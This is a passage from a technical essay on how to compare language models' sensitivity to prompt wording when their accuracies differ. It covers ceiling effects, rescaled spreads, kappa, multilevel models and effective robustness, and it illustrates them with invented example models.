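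If two models both score above 50 percent and the more accurate one has the larger spread in percentage points, that is good evidence that it is more sensitive to prompts. Log-odds and probits both map to accuracy along a curve that flattens toward 100 percent, so a given change on either scale moves accuracy less for the more accurate model. Its spread must therefore also be larger on those scales, and on any other with a curve of that shape. A smaller spread would prove little, because the flattening alone could produce it.

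Loftus also describes a test for three or more models and prompts, called double cancellation. If prompts affect all models equally on some scale, every score on that scale is the sum of a model's strength and a prompt's effect. Suppose model R under prompt B scores higher than model Q under prompt C, and Q under prompt A scores higher than model P under B. Adding the two inequalities shows that R under A must then score higher than P under C. In one of Loftus's numerical examples, the first two comparisons hold (70 to 65 and 45 to 35) but the third fails (50 to 55), so no rescaling can make the prompt effects equal across models. This test also needs overlapping scores, so a comparison of distant generations should include models of intermediate accuracy.

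Without such overlap, researchers have to justify their choice of scale by how wording affects the model. The square-root rule derived earlier assumes independent flips, and the *A*(1 − *A*) rule assumes shared shifts. The remaining methods make similar assumptions, though some of these are harder to see.

### Dividing by the largest possible spread

Mestdagh proposes the *relative variability index*, which divides a measure of variability by the largest value it could have at the observed mean:

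*V** = *V*/max(*V* given the mean).

The index runs from 0 to 1 and works for ranges as well as standard deviations. It needs no statistical model, and it corrects for the limit that the scale places on the spread.

But the largest possible standard deviation depends on the number of prompts as well as on accuracy. With five prompts averaging 97 percent, the standard deviation is largest when four prompts score 100 percent and one scores 85. With 50 prompts, it is largest when 48 score 100 percent, one scores 50 and one scores zero. The table applies the index to the two invented models.

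| Number of prompts | Older model | Newer model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.067 | 0.089 | +33% |
| 12 | 0.077 | 0.058 | −25% |
| 50 | 0.074 | 0.038 | −48% |
| Very many | 0.075 | 0.035 | −53% |

The accuracies and standard deviations are the same in every row, yet the newer model looks more sensitive with five prompts and much less sensitive with 50. The index effectively divides by the error rate when there are few prompts and by √(*A*(1 − *A*)) when there are many.

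Even with many prompts, the index can undercorrect for the mean. In Mestdagh's simulations, it fully removed the dependence on the mean for some distributions, but not for values with a small, normally distributed spread in log-odds. Shared shifts in accuracy have this kind of spread, so more accurate models would still look steadier on the index.

The index always equals 1 on individual right-or-wrong results, for the same reason that the per-item correction of agent scores failed. Near the ceiling, it also magnifies measurement errors along with the spread. Mestdagh recommends giving such cases less weight in later analysis by making each case's weight proportional to the square of its largest possible spread. For very many prompts, that square is *A*(1 − *A*), so the newer model would get less than a fifth of the older model's weight.

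*Cohen's h* makes almost the same correction in a less obvious way. It compares two accuracies, *p*₁ and *p*₂, after a transformation that stretches both ends of the scale:

*h* = 2 arcsin √*p*₁ − 2 arcsin √*p*₂.

For small differences in accuracy, *h* equals the difference divided by √(*A*(1 − *A*)). *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) uses *h* to measure how accuracy changes when questions are reworded. It reports one version that keeps the direction of each change and one that ignores it. The two differed widely, which suggests that gains and losses partly cancelled out. Using *h* to compare models of very different accuracy implicitly assumes that flips are independent.

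Many researchers would instead add accuracy as a control variable in a linear regression. Mestdagh describes this as the most common approach and points out that it removes only the linear part of the relation, while *A*(1 − *A*) is curved. It also works badly when the predictors are closely related, as release date and accuracy usually are, because it can barely separate their effects.

### Agreement beyond chance

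Cohen's kappa, introduced earlier, works with results on individual items instead of total scores. If *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two prompts agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected from their accuracies alone, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ).

The older model's results agree on 84 percent of items, and accuracy alone would give 68 percent, so kappa is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5. The newer model's results agree on 97.1 percent, and accuracy alone would give 94.2 percent, so kappa is again 0.5. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* proves that, when the accuracies are equal, a kappa of 0.5 is what we would see if half of the time the second prompt's result were a copy of the first prompt's, and otherwise it were an independent draw.

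Kappa can be low despite high agreement when almost all answers are correct. Statisticians call this a paradox. *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (Gwet, 2008) discusses two raters who classify 125 people. Both choose "positive" for 118 of them, and they disagree on the other seven. They agree 94.4 percent of the time, but kappa is −0.02. (Gwet gives −0.03, which is the value of a closely related coefficient.)

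The result is less paradoxical if the raters are two prompts and "positive" means a correct answer. The prompts' accuracies are 98.4 and 96.0 percent, and two unrelated sets of results with those accuracies would agree 94.5 percent of the time. Kappa correctly indicates that failing an item under one prompt doesn't help predict failing it under the other.

The main problem with this conclusion is that it rests on seven errors. If one of the 118 items had been wrong under both prompts instead of right under both, kappa would be 0.20. With two such items, it would be 0.34. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* simulated pairs of classifiers with a true kappa of 0.5 and found that the 95 percent interval still spanned about 0.2 with 400 items. The intervals were widest near the ceiling and the floor, where small samples also underestimated kappa on average.

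Gwet proposes an alternative coefficient, AC1, that avoids the paradox and equals 0.94 for the 125 people. It assumes that raters agree by chance only when at least one of them guesses, and that guessing is rare when nearly everyone gets the same classification. That is reasonable for doctors making a diagnosis, but here it makes AC1 depend on accuracy. The two invented models have the same kappa, but AC1 is 0.76 for the one with 80 percent accuracy and 0.97 for the one with 97 percent. Switching to AC1 because kappa looks too low would therefore bring back the ceiling effect.

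Kappa also has a low maximum when both prompts score near the ceiling but differ in accuracy. If one prompt scores 99 percent and the other 95, they must disagree on at least 4 percent of items, and kappa can't exceed (0.96 − 0.941)/(1 − 0.941) = 0.32. If they score 62 and 58 percent, the same four-point gap allows a kappa of up to 0.92. If one prompt is perfect and the other isn't, kappa is zero regardless of the other's accuracy. Kappa is therefore easiest to interpret when all prompts have similar accuracy.

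A related approach works for requests that have no correct answer. Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, gave models requests in areas such as travel and health, along with versions reworded by translating them through several languages and back. They assigned a value to each response and divided it by the standard deviation of all values in that area. They then split the variance into parts due to the user's intent, the wording and leftover randomness.

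Among the five Llama and Gemma models tested, the larger ones generally responded more to differences in intent and were also more sensitive to wording. Both can increase together because the intent, wording and randomness parts add up to 1, so the first two can grow if randomness shrinks. The wording part also depends on how different the chosen requests are from one another. Adding a few very unusual requests would increase the intent part and make every model look less sensitive to wording.

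### Comparing at equal accuracy

If two models have the same accuracy, each scale in the opening table divides both spreads by the same number, so the comparison comes out the same on every scale. One way to match accuracy is to give the newer model harder items, but selecting them carelessly creates a false result.

Suppose researchers take the 30 items out of 1,000 that the newer model got wrong under prompt A and add 120 at random from those it got right. Its accuracy on these 150 items is 80 percent under prompt A. But many of the 30 failures were specific to that prompt. With a within-item correlation of 0.5, the model will get 48.5 percent of them right under another prompt, and it will still get 98.5 percent of the other 120 right. Its accuracy under a fresh prompt is therefore

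(30 × 0.485 + 120 × 0.985)/150 = 88.5 percent.

This is *regression to the mean*: items chosen for an extreme result tend to give a less extreme one next time. Under the same beta distribution as the constant-correlation model, the newer model's results on two fresh prompts will differ on about 8 percent of the 150 items. The older model, at 80 percent accuracy, flips on 16 percent of items. The newer model therefore looks half as sensitive, although both had the same correlation on the full test.

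Researchers should select items on one set of prompts and measure sensitivity on another. In this example, they would notice that accuracy rises to 88.5 percent under fresh prompts, and include fewer easy items until it fell to 80 percent. About 37 of every 100 items would then be ones the model had previously failed. This raises the flip rate to 13.6 percent, much closer to 16. The remaining difference arises because the selected items are a mixture of very easy and fairly hard ones, while difficulty varies more gradually on the older model's test. Researchers should therefore match both accuracy and the spread of difficulty.

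Matching models is often easier than matching items. A small newer model may have the same accuracy as a large older one on the full benchmark, so nobody has to select items. The two 70-billion-parameter Llama models in Brittlebench had nearly the same accuracy, with the further advantage of equal size. Such a comparison gives some evidence of how training has changed between generations, but it may not apply to the newest flagship model, which may have no older counterpart of equal accuracy.

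### Multilevel logistic models

A *multilevel logistic model* can use all the results at once. For each language model, it describes the log-odds of a correct answer to item *i* under prompt *v* as

*a* − *d*ᵢ + *s*ᵥ + *t*ᵢᵥ,

where

- *a* is the language model's overall ability,
- *d*ᵢ is the difficulty of the item for that language model,
- *s*ᵥ is the prompt's effect on all items, and
- *t*ᵢᵥ is the prompt's additional effect on that one item.

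The statistical software estimates a standard deviation for each of the last three terms. The standard deviation of *s* measures shifts shared across items, and the standard deviation of *t* measures how much the effect of a prompt varies from item to item. Researchers can compare both figures between generations, but estimating *t* properly requires repeated runs.

NIST applied models of this general type to results from 22 frontier language models. The resulting estimates were often more precise than simple averages, but they depend on further assumptions, some of which evaluators can check against the data.

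Separating the two kinds of prompt effect reverses the result of the invented comparison. With 1,000 items and a correlation of 0.5, independent flips contribute about 0.89 points to the older model's standard deviation and 0.38 points to the newer model's. Removing them leaves √(3² − 0.89²) = 2.86 points and √(0.6² − 0.38²) = 0.46 points. In log-odds, these are 2.86/16 = 0.18 and 0.46/2.91 = 0.16. The newer model's standard deviation in log-odds is now 11 percent lower than the older model's, whereas in the opening table it was 10 percent higher.

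The method still assumes a scale, because a logistic model works in log-odds. A probit scale would be just as defensible, and the choice can matter near the ceiling.

A less obvious difficulty is that these models measure a prompt's effect on a single item, while a spread in accuracy reflects its effect on the average. If many items are so easy or so hard that no prompt changes the result, the average moves less than a typical item does. With normally distributed difficulty, the shift in the average, in probits, is

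shift for a single item/√(1 + σ²),

where σ is the standard deviation of difficulty, measured relative to the randomness in a single answer. If σ is 1 for the older model and 2 for the newer one, the effects on single items are 1.41 and 2.24 times as large as those on the average. The 18 percent fall in probits then becomes a 30 percent rise. At 97 percent accuracy, the few errors reveal little about σ, so the answer depends heavily on the assumption that difficulty follows a bell curve.

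One faulty prompt can also dominate the estimates. Messing excluded an MMLU prompt that didn't ask for a letter as the answer, because many replies to it were cut off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of error due to prompts from 2.7 to 70 percent. In a multilevel model, this would look like high sensitivity to wording, so researchers should check the accuracy under each prompt before interpreting a standard deviation.

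### Effective robustness in image classification

Researchers who study image classifiers faced a similar problem and solved it by comparing each model with many others. A classifier usually does worse on new photographs than on the test set its developers used, but classifiers that are more accurate on that test set also do better on the new photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model whose accuracy drops from 80 to 75 percent and another whose accuracy drops from 90 to 76. The second model does slightly better on the new images, even though its accuracy drops much more.

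They define *effective robustness* as

accuracy on the new images − β(accuracy on the original images),

where β is the accuracy that ordinary models with the same original accuracy achieve on the new images. They estimated β from 78 standard models by fitting a straight line in log-odds, and then tested 204 models against it. Only models above the line get credit for robustness. Most techniques that were supposed to make models more robust gave no such advantage on naturally different images. Training on much more data sometimes did, and three of the best models of this kind were between 1.1 and 2.1 points above the line.

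Taori and colleagues separately report *relative robustness*, the change in accuracy on the new images compared with the same model before the intervention. On consecutive video frames, models trained to resist deliberate attacks were 6.7 points above the line on average, but their relative robustness was −8.5 points. They had lost so much accuracy overall that users would have been better off with the original models. A language model could likewise become less sensitive to wording than expected from its accuracy and still be a worse choice.

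The method works because the relation is regular. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that a straight line in probits explained 99.6 percent of the variance among 219 models on a remade version of ImageNet, the standard collection of labeled photographs. Changing a model's design, its training time or the amount of training data of the same kind moved it along the same line.

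*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) offers an explanation. If each model has a level of skill and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve, a model's accuracy on both test sets, in probits, is a linear function of its skill, so one accuracy is a linear function of the other. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) found similar lines for models that answer questions about written passages. It compared scores on an established test with scores on four new ones, and straight lines in probits explained 94 to 99 percent of the variance.

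But the line is an observation, not a law, and it sometimes fails:

- On tissue images from a new hospital, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95 percent accuracy on the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 to 95 percent.
- In wildlife photographs, models with earlier training on other images followed a different line from those without it. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) also fits separate lines to models trained on different image collections.
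- *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that the relation stays curved even in probits when the images contain misleading correlations, such as a background that usually goes with one category.

### What a version for prompts would need

There appears to be no published version of effective robustness for prompt wording. Copying the original formula wouldn't be enough, because rewording often leaves average accuracy almost unchanged while many individual results flip. Nearly every model would lie close to the line, including very sensitive ones. The quantity to predict from accuracy should therefore be the flip rate:

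effective stability = expected flip rate at the model's accuracy − observed flip rate.

If ordinary models at 97 percent accuracy flip on 2.9 percent of items, a model with the same accuracy that flips on 1.5 percent has an effective stability of 1.4 points, the difference between the two rates. Because the expected rate comes from other models, this method doesn't assume that the within-item correlation stays constant as accuracy rises.

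Researchers would need item-level results from dozens of models on the same questions and prompts. They should estimate accuracy and the flip rate on separate halves of the questions; otherwise, a few lucky answers would raise accuracy and lower the flip rate together. They would also have to choose which models count as ordinary. Taori and colleagues could use models without any special robustness training, but most current language models have learned from instructions in many wordings, so there is no obvious equivalent.

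The generations must overlap in accuracy as well. If all the older models score below 85 percent and all the newer ones above 95, the expected rate for the newer models is an extrapolation. If researchers fit one curve to both groups, they will mistake any real improvement in the newer models for an effect of accuracy. Including large older models and small newer ones would help with both problems.

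*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* provides some of the data needed, from 34 models tested on original and paraphrased questions. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases, although their ranking stayed largely the same. The paper suggests that models may have overfitted to older benchmarks, for example by seeing the questions in training. This would inflate their baseline accuracy on the original wordings, so a version of the test that varies prompts should also measure accuracy on reworded questions.

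### A reporting procedure

No single correction works in all cases, so a fair report should let readers see whether the conclusion depends on the choice of correction. The following steps would do this.

1. **Use the same items and prompts for every model,** and choose the prompts by the rules for a fair prompt set described earlier.
2. **Run every prompt several times** and subtract run-to-run noise. For the newer model, Wang's rule of thumb gives a noise standard deviation of 0.38 points for one run of 1,000 items. That is large enough to produce 40 percent of the variance behind an uncorrected spread of 0.6 points.
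3. **Print accuracy beside every spread,** along with the number of items and prompts. Readers can then apply other corrections themselves.
4. **Report raw flip rates,** with the rate at which repeated runs disagree next to them.
5. **Give the spread on two scales,** SD/√(*A*(1 − *A*)) and SD/(*A*(1 − *A*)), unless there is good evidence that either independent flips or shared shifts dominate.
6. **Give an interval for each comparison** that reflects the choice of prompts and items. Repeated runs alone make intervals too narrow. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work in a computer's command line, Messing found that the published intervals separated four of the 16 neighboring pairs of models. After allowing for the choice of tasks and of the software around the model, all 16 pairs overlapped.
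7. **Write "undecided" when the scales disagree.** The newer model is less sensitive than its accuracy implies only if the intervals on both scales show a fall, and more sensitive only if both show a rise.

With 50 prompts, the 95 percent interval for a ratio of two standard deviations runs from about 0.75 to 1.33 times the estimate. This assumes that the accuracies are normally distributed and unrelated between the models. If the same prompts tend to suit both models, the true interval is narrower.

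| Scale | Newer model's spread divided by older model's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| SD/√(*A*(1 − *A*)) | 0.47 | 0.35 to 0.62 |
| SD/(*A*(1 − *A*)) | 1.10 | 0.83 to 1.46 |

The newer model's total score clearly varies less between prompts, but the results don't settle whether the model is less sensitive to wording. It would count as less sensitive on both scales if its standard deviation were below about 0.4 points, and as more sensitive on both if it were above about 1.7 points.

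Testing more prompts would only partly narrow this undecided zone. Even with perfect estimates, it would run from 0.55 to 1.28 points, because the scales give different results when the models' accuracies are this far apart. If the newer model averaged 85 percent instead of 97, the zone would shrink to between 2.4 and 2.7 points. Finding a comparison where the models have similar accuracy is therefore more useful than adding prompts.
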